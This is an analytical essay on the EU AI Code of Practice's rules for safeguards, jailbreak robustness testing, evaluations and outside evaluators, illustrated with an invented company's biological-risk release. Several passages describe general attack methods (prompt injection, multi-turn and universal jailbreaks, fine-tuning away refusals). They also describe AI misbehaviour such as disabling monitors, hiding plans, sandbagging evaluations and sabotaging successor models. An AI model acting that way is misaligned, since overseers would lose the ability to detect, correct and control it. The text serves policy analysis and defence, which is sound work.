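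Since "sufficiently" depends on Commitment 4, a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. A jailbreak that produces working instructions for a nerve agent clearly affects whether the systemic risks are acceptable, but one that produces an insulting poem doesn't. A filter that is sufficient for one model can also be insufficient for a more capable successor, because each harmful answer it fails to block may do more damage. A company that leaves its safeguards unchanged while its models improve could therefore fall below the standard even if nobody discovers a new jailbreak.

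Adversarial pressure includes more than jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. An attacker might also hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, or split a dangerous task into many harmless-looking requests. Which attacks matter depends on how the company releases the model, and above all on whether outsiders can get the weights or fine-tune the model (discussed in the section on model weights).

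Commitment 5 also covers the model's entire lifecycle. A safeguard that was sufficient at release may be inadequate three months later if a new attack has spread.

### The eight example safeguards

Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of safeguard in Measure 5.1 without assigning them to particular risks, but each kind suits some risks better than others.

Filtering and cleaning the training data works best where dangerous knowledge is specialised, as is much of what someone would need to build a biological or chemical weapon. It is less suited to cyber offence, because the knowledge that helps an attacker break into software also helps a programmer repair it. It would hardly work against manipulation, because examples of persuasion are found throughout ordinary writing. The Code's own example, which concerns loss of control, is filtering out data that could teach a model to produce an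 unfaithful "chain of thought", in which the reasoning it writes out before answering doesn't reflect how it reached the answer.

Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs can catch a request for a toxin recipe or a piece of attack code even after the model has agreed to help. Manipulation is harder to detect, because each message in a long conversation may look harmless and only the overall pattern reveals it. For loss of control, a monitor can track how a model uses its tools. These measures work only while the traffic passes through software that the developer or a cooperative customer controls.

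Changing the model's behaviour includes training it to refuse requests or give unhelpful answers. This can address every kind of misuse that the model recognises, but jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks aim to defeat it. Training can also make a model less likely to deceive people. However, the Code notes in its rules for Model Reports that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify.

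Staged access, such as admitting vetted users first and others as monitoring allows, works well for CBRN and cyber offence risks, where relatively few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous answers. It works less well for manipulation, because a vetted advertising agency could be the manipulator. Staging reduces the number of people who can attack a weak filter while the developer improves it, but it doesn't make the filter itself stronger.

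A developer can also offer tools that help others reduce the risk. If its model is good at finding software flaws, it might let hospitals and the maintainers of widely used programs scan their code before attackers get a similar model. Tools for detecting coordinated fake accounts could help platforms counter manipulation. Because this protection lies outside the model, a jailbreak doesn't undo it.

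Techniques for "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" would quantify the model's behaviour, for example by demonstrating an upper limit on how often it takes a forbidden action. In principle they could apply to any of the four risks, but someone must first define the forbidden behaviour precisely, which is easier for sending data outside a particular network than for manipulating people.

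The list also includes techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Agents might have identifiers, so a website could block a harmful agent and trace it to its operator. Specialised communication protocols could limit what agents can ask of one another, and monitoring tools could record incidents. These techniques are most relevant to cyber offence and loss of control.

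The last entry allows for emerging safeguards. Its two examples are ways to make a model's chain of thought transparent and defences against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations".

### When the model undermines the safeguard

In that final example, loss of control, the model itself may work against a safeguard even if every user is honest, whereas jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks involve a person who wants something from the model.

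A model might switch off the program that monitors it, hide its plans from anyone who reads its reasoning, or behave well only while it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. The third draft illustrated an unacceptable tier with a more drastic example, a model that sabotages its developer's future models by poisoning their training data and planting hidden flaws in the code that runs them. It suggested staying below that tier through monitoring, fine-tuning, security measures and "AI control" protocols, which are meant to keep a model safe even if it is working against its developers.

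Vetting customers does nothing about a model that misbehaves on the developer's own computers, and a filter is of little use if the model has permission to edit it. A developer would do better with safeguards that the model can't alter, such as a separate monitoring program or a rule that a person must approve certain actions.

A signatory that tested its loss-of-control safeguards only against human jailbreakers would be reading Measure 5.1 too narrowly. The measure's main sentence doesn't mention this kind of pressure, and both of its examples are attacks by people, but "e.g." means the list isn't exhaustive. The safety margin also has to allow for subversion, and the last example safeguard explicitly mentions the problem.

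### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. "Best practice" is what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess or mitigate such risk at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

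If all the large developers used the same kind of output filter, and a university group had published a better one that no company had adopted, the companies' filter would be best practice and the university's would be state of the art. Either could be appropriate, depending on the risk.

Under recital (a) of the Code, appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. A company can hardly claim to have ruled out biological risk if its model has just reached a dangerous biological tier, so the state of the art will usually be the minimum for the highest-risk models.

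A company with a state-of-the-art safeguard may still have an unacceptable risk, for example if a skilled attacker can break the best available filter within an afternoon. Measure 4.2 would then prohibit the release. However, safeguards only have to be "necessary" for their purpose, so a company needn't use the strongest ones available if weaker ones keep the risk acceptable.

None of the three definitions sets a number, such as the share of jailbreaks a filter must stop or how many hours it must withstand an expert's attacks. Safeguards are appropriate if they serve the purpose of mitigation, which is to make risk acceptable, and the signatory defines acceptable risk in its own Framework. The signatory must describe in the Model Report how its safeguards meet Measure 5.1 and where their limits lie. If it relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method to show that it follows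 the Code, it must also be able to justify that choice to the AI Office on request.

### A biological-risk tier, from test to release

Larkspur, an invented company, sells access to a model only through an API, so customers send requests to Larkspur's servers and never hold the weights. Larkspur's Framework has three tiers for biological risk. In tier 1, the model helps a beginner no more than textbooks and a search engine do. In tier 2, it substantially helps people with basic training to reproduce a known biological agent. In tier 3, it helps experts to create something worse.

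Larkspur measures tier 2 with a trial that uses harmless stand-in laboratory tasks. Half the volunteers use a search engine, and the other half use a helpful-only version of the model, which has no refusal training. Tier 2 begins when the second group completes twice as many tasks as the first. Because the testers may have missed some of the model's abilities, Larkspur adds a safety margin and treats any ratio above 1.5 as tier 2. The trial's ratio is 1.7, so the model counts as tier 2.

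Larkspur's Framework classes tier 2 without safeguards as unacceptable, so Larkspur can't release the model yet. It trains the model to refuse dangerous biological requests, adds a filter that checks requests and replies, and closes its fine-tuning service for this model so that customers can't train the refusals away. Then it repeats the assessment, adding attacks on the safeguards.

Suppose the refusal training alone stops 90% of jailbreak attempts and the filter alone stops 95%. If the two fail independently, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of attempts get past both. But a single trick, such as putting the request in code, may get past both. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past the filter also gets past the refusal training, so 5% succeed. Larkspur uses 5% as its safety margin.

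An attacker can also try repeatedly. Even at a 0.5% success rate, two hundred independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Larkspur decides to suspend any account after five suspicious requests and to check customers' identities so that they can't easily open new accounts. Five attempts at 5% each still give a 23% chance of getting at least one forbidden answer. Larkspur's biologists judge that an attacker would need dozens of correct answers, and therefore many false identities, so the company finds the risk acceptable.

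Larkspur releases the model to existing business customers first and to everyone else two months later. In its Model Report, it explains its reasoning and states that the justification would fail if somebody published a jailbreak that reliably bypassed both the refusals and the filter. If that happens, the risk is no longer acceptable by Larkspur's own reasoning, and the company must restrict or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem and reassessed the risk.

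The Code set the order of these steps and required Larkspur to justify each one. Larkspur decided everything else: the stand-in tasks, the ratio of two, the 5%, and that dozens of answers were too many for an attacker to collect. A rival with an identical model could start tier 2 at a ratio of four, conclude that its model hadn't reached that tier, and release it with much lighter safeguards. The AI Office could dispute the rival's choice of tier, but the rival would not have failed to meet any figure set in the Code.

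### Keeping biomedical work possible

Larkspur could have made its safeguards stronger by blocking every question about viruses, but that would also have made the model useless to anyone developing a vaccine. Recital (f) counts targeted methods as progress in safety. Its example is reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and it acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort than a blunt method.

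However, a precise filter may be easier to get past. If it lets vaccine researchers ask about a pathogen, an attacker can pose as a researcher. Vetted access partly solves this problem, because the developer checks who is asking and doesn't have to rely on the wording of the request. Larkspur could give fuller answers to laboratories it has verified and keep the strict filter for everyone else. People with good reasons to ask but no recognised institution, such as students or researchers at very small firms, would still face the strict filter.

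The recital encourages precision, but no measure limits how many legitimate requests a safeguard may block. A signatory that blocked too many would probably get complaints from customers before it got any from the AI Office. The same recital gives credit to providers that achieve equal or better safety by more efficient means, which should make companies less wary of departing from standard methods.

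### How the standard changed between drafts

The final text is the first version to name jailbreaking in the standard for safeguards, but the earlier versions don't show the standard growing steadily stricter.

| Version | Standard for safeguards | Tiers | Decision to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Proportional to the severity of the risk; at a minimum, keep it below an "intolerable" level | Must include a tier that is intolerable without safeguards | The company sets the conditions; a cost-benefit analysis may justify going ahead |
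| Second draft | Proportional and state of the art; reduce risks to acceptable levels | Each identified risk needs an unacceptable tier, on a scale comparable between companies where possible | The company sets conditions for stopping, and must show that risk is below the unacceptable level before it resumes |
| Third draft | Proportionate and state of the art; reduce risks to acceptable levels, and further as appropriate | Compulsory only for the four selected risks, with an unacceptable tier for each; no common scale | If a risk is unacceptable, the company reduces it and reassesses before proceeding |
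| Final text | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under attack | Required unless unsuitable, and always for the four specified risks; one tier must lie ahead of the model | The company proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |

Measure 12 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required companies to match safeguards to tiers of severity. It described only three broad kinds of safeguard: changes to the model's behaviour, protections around the model and tools for other people. Companies had to state the limitations of their safeguards, but the measure set no standard for resisting attack. The draft also allowed a company to proceed past one of its own stopping points if a cost-benefit analysis supported doing so. For example, a developer might have argued that a model's value to medicine outweighed the risk of misuse.

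The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed that route, although it still encouraged companies to consider the benefits of releasing a model. It also newly required safeguards to be state of the art and listed six that companies were "encouraged to consider". When a company explained why its safeguards would reduce an unacceptable risk to an acceptable level, it had to allow for a margin of safety. Again, the commitment on safeguards mentioned neither jailbreaking nor fine-tuning attacks.

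Commitment II.6 of the third draft did not mention robustness either. It kept the two requirements and extended the list to seven safeguards. Elsewhere in the draft, the commitment on risk analysis required companies to consider how effective and robust their safeguards were, and a recital recommended continuous checks, for example by people or programs that simulate attacks, or by paying members of the public to report weaknesses. The final text moved robustness into the standard itself.

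The practical change may be smaller than the change in wording. The second and third drafts already required safeguards to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and a filter that anyone can jailbreak wouldn't have done that for a dangerous model. But under those drafts a company could more easily have cited its modern filter without further explanation. Now it has to explain in its Model Report how the filter meets a standard that explicitly includes robustness.

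Other changes loosened the text. "State-of-the-art" was removed from the safeguard commitment and now appears, in a weaker form, in recital (a). The third draft required companies to reduce risks further "as appropriate" even after they had become acceptable, but the final commitment does not. The third draft also required companies to use best efforts to release models in stages where necessary, but staging is now only one of the eight examples. A company also no longer has to identify a tier at which the risk is unacceptable. It only has to identify a tier that its model hasn't reached and describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

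### Who decides what is strong enough

In the second draft, the chairs gave their main reason for a flexible standard. They wrote that technical mitigation was a developing field with few solutions known to work, and that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or "actively counterproductive". They preferred to specify the outcome, safeguards in proportion to the risk.

The removal of the Code's performance indicators supports them. The second draft set numerical targets for many of its measures, such as the share of evaluations that had to be state of the art. The chairs removed these indicators in the third draft, in several cases because they were "vulnerable to specification gaming", which means that a developer could meet the target without achieving its purpose. A numerical standard for jailbreaks would have the same weakness. If the Code required a model to resist 99% of a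 published list of attacks, a developer could train the model on that list and pass, and the model might still fail against attacks that weren't on it.

Flexibility also lets a company choose safeguards that suit its product. Larkspur could easily meet a standard written around account suspension, but a company that publishes its weights couldn't meet it because it has no way to suspend accounts.

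One objection is that the Code lets signatories decide what their safeguards must achieve as well as how to achieve it. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, chooses the safety margin, decides how much risk is acceptable and then judges whether its safeguards are strong enough, though it has a commercial interest in the answer. The definition of best practice also depends on what providers themselves accept, so if all of them are lax, the standard will be too.

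Several parts of the Code give the AI Office grounds to reject a weak standard. The state of the art isn't limited to what companies already do. A signatory must explain how its criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, and following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. But the Office would have to argue each case on its merits against a company that knows its own model far better.

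The chairs' arguments justify flexibility about safeguards better than they justify flexibility about acceptable risk. Filters go out of date within months, but the amount of help with a biological weapon that society will tolerate does not change that quickly. The second draft moved towards a shared standard for acceptable risk by calling for tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible. The chairs dropped this in the third draft because it conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. That explains the inconsistency, but not why the freedom should take priority over a comparable scale.

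A better argument for their choice is that nobody can yet calculate with any confidence how likely a given model is to contribute to an attack, so a common limit such as "one chance in a million per year" would look more exact than it was. But common tiers based on capabilities, which companies have to measure anyway, would still be possible. All signatories could, for instance, use the same laboratory trial and the same ratio for their second biological tier, and remain free to choose their safeguards.

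The third draft kept one route to such agreement by requiring companies to align their criteria with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or with AI Office guidance where available. Measure 4.1 of the final text has no equivalent requirement. The AI Office can still influence the criteria, because recital (i) requires the chapter to be read in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act.

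## Testing whether safeguards hold against attack

Once a signatory has decided how strong its safeguards must be, it has to test whether they meet that standard. Measure 3.2 requires it to evaluate the model for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues give examples ranging from question sets with known answers to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for.

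The detailed rules in Appendix 3 call for separate measurements of what the model can do without safeguards (Appendix 3.2) and how well the safeguards work (Appendix 3.3).

Neither result is very informative without the other, and Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model is "fully elicited".

Appendix 3 applies to the full assessment that a signatory must complete before releasing a model. Signatories must also run lighter tests at set points in the model's life, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of computation, but these tests needn't follow the appendix. A company can automatically test a model against known jailbreaks every night, but it can't rely on that alone to decide whether to release the model.

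### What the model can do without its safeguards

The Code calls the deliberate work of finding out what a model can do "model elicitation". Testers may give the model more computing time, better prompts or tools such as a web browser. They may also fine-tune it or add "scaffolding", which is software that helps a model work through a long job in steps. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk that testers will fail to bring out an ability or that the model will hide it.

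Testers can easily miss much of what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has studied more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that in late 2024 the best scaffolding from outside developers raised the average success rate on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. The gap later narrowed, but a company that had tested only the basic set-up in late 2024 would have seriously underestimated what its customers could do.

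Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly in a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming, although a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on models' written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its plan.

The appendix also sets a minimum for elicitation, which is that testers must at least match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the signatory's own risk scenarios. If a scenario features a criminal group with skilled programmers, testers who only type questions into a chat window do not meet this minimum. A company whose scenarios featured only lone beginners would face a much lower one. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was stricter, since it called for the "upper limit"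 of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities. The final glossary still defines elicitation by the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", so a company shouldn't stop at what a beginner could manage.

Tests must also match how the model is expected to be used. If customers will connect it to their email and files, the tests must include equivalent tools.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests of the two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated computer network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and warns that the results don't reflect public use. This is the right condition for Appendix 3.2 because it shows what an attacker would gain from a jailbreak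 that worked throughout. Appendix 3.3 covers how hard such a jailbreak would be to find.

Testers can also measure a model's effect on people, in what the Code calls a human uplift study. In one by AISI, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who used only the internet.

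An odds ratio of 4.7 means the success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. For instance, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would put the other group's success rate at about 54%.

### What public benchmarks cover

The easiest way to measure capability is with a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well such benchmarks cover the Code's risks in *Bench-2-CoP*. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which appear in the published reports of large AI developers. A language model then labelled each question by which of the Code's capabilities and tendencies it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

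Only 17 questions tested CBRN capabilities and 31 tested offensive cyber capabilities. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research, all of which matter for loss of control.

The 88.2% coverage of harmful manipulation that Prandi and colleagues report is misleading because it includes every question on made-up facts or social bias, and counts a question more than once if it has several labels. Just 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

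Most of the six benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, so they contain few CBRN and cyber questions. The study left out specialised tests, including one from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic both report using, and it couldn't cover confidential ones. Developers may therefore be testing for these risks in ways the study didn't examine. The study does show that scores on the best-known benchmarks provide almost no evidence about these risks, and none of the six benchmarks measures how a safeguard performs under attack.

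### How well the safeguards work

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test a safeguard more thoroughly the more they rely on it. A company whose model is useless to chemical attackers, even when its capabilities are fully elicited, needn't spend weeks attacking its chemical filter. Larkspur, the invented company whose release depended on refusals, a filter and account checks, would have to attack all three.

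This focuses effort where a failure would do the most harm, but it also makes the safeguard tests depend on the capability tests. If testers fail to bring out a dangerous ability, the model appears to need only light safeguards, and the company has little reason to test even those thoroughly.

The signatory must use state-of-the-art techniques and take three things into account:

1. **Whether the safeguards work as planned.** This includes failures that involve no clever attack. An engineer may have forgotten to switch on the filter for a new product, for example. AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly, without any jailbreak.
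2. **Whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them.** The wording covers the past as well as the present, so a company can't ignore a jailbreak that users have already published just because its own testers didn't find it.
3. **How likely their effectiveness is to change.** This calls for a forecast. If outsiders had broken each of a company's last five filters within two months, the company should expect much the same of the sixth.

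The appendix doesn't specify a unit of measurement, so one signatory could report the share of attacks that succeeded while another reports the hours its testers needed. The AI Office couldn't easily compare the two.

It doesn't mention languages either, though the third draft called for best efforts to cover all major European languages where relevant. Language coverage matters because, as AISI points out, an attacker may talk to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring program can't understand. A company that tested its filter only in English could miss this weakness.

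### Why a single success rate isn't enough

Larkspur found that small success rates add up over repeated attempts. If 0.1% of jailbreak attempts succeed, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 100 independent attempts, about 63% in 1,000 (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and over 99% in 5,000.

Establishing such a low rate also takes many tests. If a company makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be close to 1%, because a run of 300 failures would happen about 5% of the time at that rate. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

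But real attempts aren't independent. If one of 1,000 tricks always works and the others never do, the average success rate is again 0.1%. A tester who reported only that average would miss how much an attacker's chances depend on their method. An attacker who picks a trick at random and repeats it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of ever succeeding, but one who tries each trick once is certain to succeed.

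Attackers can also learn from a refusal, which may reveal the word that triggered the filter. They can use a series of harmless-looking messages to lead up to a request that the model would have refused at the start. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the technology company Cisco got information on biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. Testing each model only with isolated messages could have produced a much lower figure.

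Once an attacker has found a trick that works, further successes may take almost no effort. Larkspur judged its risk acceptable because an attacker would need dozens of forbidden answers and had only a small chance of getting each one. A "universal" jailbreak, which works across many requests, would invalidate that reasoning. But a company can make later attempts harder by suspending accounts or fixing the weakness, so an attack success rate measured without those defences may overstate the danger.

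### What recent attacks on safeguards have shown

AISI has worked with developers to attack the safeguards of several leading systems, and has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The jailbroken systems generally gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A successful attacker therefore gets access to roughly the capabilities that the Appendix 3.2 tests measure.

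Expert testers attacked the biological safeguards of two AI systems released six months apart. They broke the earlier system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later system's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

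Under Appendix 3.3, both results would show that testers could circumvent the safeguards. The first reflects worse on the company, which could have looked up the weakness. The second shows that better safeguards can greatly increase an attacker's work, but an expert still needed only seven hours, less than one working day. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It also cautions that the comparison measured whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

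The 40-fold figure comes from only two systems, so it is weak evidence of a general trend. If the second jailbreak had taken an hour to find, the difference would have been sixfold. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

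Results for one risk don't carry over to another, either. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes to break those against other harmful content. A signatory that used its biological result as evidence of how well its cyber safeguards hold would probably overstate their strength.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It measured how much money an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

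All four developers have signed the Safety and Security chapter. Under Appendix 3.3, xAI and Google would have to take into account that testers circumvented their safeguards cheaply. Anthropic and OpenAI could cite the result in their favour, but only as evidence that their models withstood this set of attacks in July 2026. The test also shows that stronger safeguards were already in commercial use, which makes it harder for a competitor to argue that they were not feasible.

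### Validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have three qualities. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as possible within the test itself. External validity means they are a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

Tests of safeguards can easily fail on the first two. A perfect score means little if the filter was trained on the jailbreaks in the test, and an afternoon of testing is a poor guide to how safeguards will hold up against attackers who have months. The glossary's suggestions include using large samples, keeping test data out of training, and repeating evaluations with stronger or weaker prompts and safeguards.

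Reproducibility is harder to achieve because human attackers improvise and the developer may fix the weakness the next day. Publishing the exact attack would let others check the result, but it would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. The Code allows a signatory to release its methods and data securely to the AI Office instead, which is clearly better than publication for a test of biological safeguards.

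### People, access and time

Even a well-designed test can miss a weakness if the testers lack skill or time. Appendix 3.4 requires teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk being tested. So a test for biological risk needs people who can get the model to give an answer and people who can judge whether that answer would work in a laboratory. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in the field.

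The testers also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must supply enough computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that the testers can spot software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is. The same standards apply to outside testers.

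The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable testing period for most risks and methods. The third draft was more cautious, saying that such a period "could" indicate enough time. It also tied the time needed to how closely the tested model resembled the one to be released. The final text omits that condition, which is important for safeguards because four weeks spent attacking an early version may reveal little about a filter added just before launch.

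Twenty days is long enough for serious testing, since a full-time tester would have about 160 hours, compared with the seven or so that AISI's experts needed for the harder of their two systems. But one determined attacker working full-time for six months would have over 1,000 hours, and a popular model may have many attackers who share what they learn. If the testers find nothing in 20 days, the company has learned that the safeguard is hard to break, but it still needs a margin for attacks they didn't have time to try.

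Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations.

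The incident shows that external validity can conflict with safety, because the internet access that made the test realistic also let the agents do harm. The third draft had explicitly called for security measures against "harmful actions by the elicited model". Appendix 3.4 still requires appropriate security measures for evaluations, but it mentions only the risks that deeper access poses to the model's security.

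### The numerical targets that disappeared

Many of the performance indicators that the chairs dropped after the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* were about the quality of testing. The table lists the main ones alongside the current rules on the same topics.

| What the second draft measured | Target | Reason for removal in the third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of evaluations that were state of the art | 80% for the highest risk tier, 50% for lower tiers | Vulnerable to gaming | Evaluations must be at least state of the art |
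| Share with high internal and external validity | 75% | Vulnerable to gaming | Evaluations must have both |
| Share of top-tier evaluations that somebody had reproduced | 50% | Vulnerable to gaming | Results must be reproducible; actual reproduction is one way to show it |
| Share that reported uncertainty | 100% | Vulnerable to gaming | Statistical significance is an example of how to show validity |
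| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, relative to the largest internal non-safety project | 75% for the highest tiers, 33% for lower tiers | Unsuitable for many companies, and insufficient | Elicitation must be at least state of the art |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety research | 10% for larger companies | Vulnerable to gaming | Some testing must be open-ended |

A company could have gamed the first target by leaving weaker evaluations out of its Model Report. If it had run 20 evaluations, eight of them state of the art, omitting ten of the others would have raised the state-of-the-art share from 40% to 80% without improving any test. The omitted evaluations might have been the only ones that covered a particular kind of attack. Companies could also dispute which evaluations were state of the art, because the draft defined the term by what most AI safety researchers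 would accept.

The target for engineering hours rewarded effort rather than results, and the same effort would count for less at a company with one enormous commercial project than at one with several small ones. The chairs also worried that targets for sharing tools with other companies might create perverse incentives.

The case against the other two evaluation targets is weaker. A company can't easily fake a reproduction by an independent laboratory, although it could choose its simplest tests to be reproduced. It could hardly game a requirement to report uncertainty in every evaluation, and the chairs could have kept that requirement as an ordinary rule. The second draft contained such a rule in its main text, but Appendix 3 has no explicit equivalent.

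*Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the chairs moved some of the indicators into the main text. The third draft also made the standard of scientific rigour more concrete by requiring results reported to the AI Office to be as rigorous as a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal. The final Code dropped this comparison too, so the Office lost an outside standard that it could have used to challenge a weak evaluation.

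None of the second draft's indicators measured whether safeguards worked, and its commitment on safeguards had no indicator. A company could therefore have met every target for testing and still released a model that was easy to jailbreak. The final text is stronger in this respect because Appendix 3.3 explicitly requires tests under attack. Its general rules are also stricter on paper, since 80% is no longer enough.

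The AI Office lost an easy way to compare companies and notice when one had fallen behind, and it now has to read the evaluations themselves. Signatories' Model Reports must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. Five samples would probably expose a fault that affected a fifth of the results (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%), but they would almost never include a jailbreak that worked once in a thousand attempts. Signatories must also provide any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but they decide which records those are.

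The chairs could have dropped only the targets and still required every signatory to report how many attempts its testers made, how many hours they spent and how often they succeeded. The AI Office could then compare the results without giving signatories a percentage to aim for. Measure 7.3 already requires signatories to describe how they conducted and scored their evaluations, so the Office could ask for these figures in a common format without waiting for a new Code.

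## Outside evaluators and legal protection for researchers

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators in addition to testing their own safeguards. A company has a commercial interest in the results of its own tests, and its testers may miss the same weaknesses as the colleagues who built the filters.

### Outside testing before release

The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a signatory might have one organisation test its model for biological risk and another for cyber offence. A signatory can do without an outside evaluator for a given risk only if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, or the signatory has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one.

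A signatory can rely on a failed search only if it started early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. Samwald and colleagues give the example of a public call open for 20 business days. Testing should usually take another 20, so a signatory that opened its call eight weeks before a release would have no time left to negotiate a contract. If the search fails, the signatory may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

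Outside evaluators are entitled to the same access, information and time as the company's own team, although the company may run background checks on them. The company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies without their express permission. Otherwise it could watch the attacks, block only those, and make its filter look stronger than it is.

The Code is less clear on whether outside evaluators must attack the safeguards. They must conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the rules on testing safeguards under attack. But a signatory could argue that those rules apply to its evaluations as a whole, and have outsiders measure only what the model can do. That would be a poor reading if the signatory relies heavily on a filter to call the risk acceptable, because the filter is then what most needs an independent check.

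The signatory must include any available reports from the evaluators in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must also state whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model. If it used no outside evaluator, it must show which exception applied.

### Who counts as independent and qualified

The Code's glossary defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach conclusions free from the signatory's control, with safeguards such as contract terms and a conflict-of-interest policy.

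The definition doesn't specify how much money an evaluator may take from the company it tests. If any fee created financial dependence, hardly any commercial evaluator would qualify as independent. An evaluator that earned 80% of its income from one developer would surely be dependent on it, but the Code sets no percentage at which dependence begins. A rival developer's employee could count as independent, since only ties to the signatory matter.

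An evaluator is adequately qualified if it has significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. If it needs access to commercially confidential information, it must also agree to protect it. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirmed that a provider could turn down an evaluator that refused to do so, even if that left the provider with no qualified evaluator. A provider could therefore make its search for an evaluator more likely to fail by setting very broad confidentiality terms.

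### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

Appendix 2 sets out the other exception, which a signatory has to justify in its Model Report. It starts with the older model, which can serve as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk under three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
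2. The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. It must not foresee the risk arising in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and no other reason to think the risk has increased. The signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison.

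The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It's of little use to a company releasing a much more capable model, because its benchmark scores would be higher.

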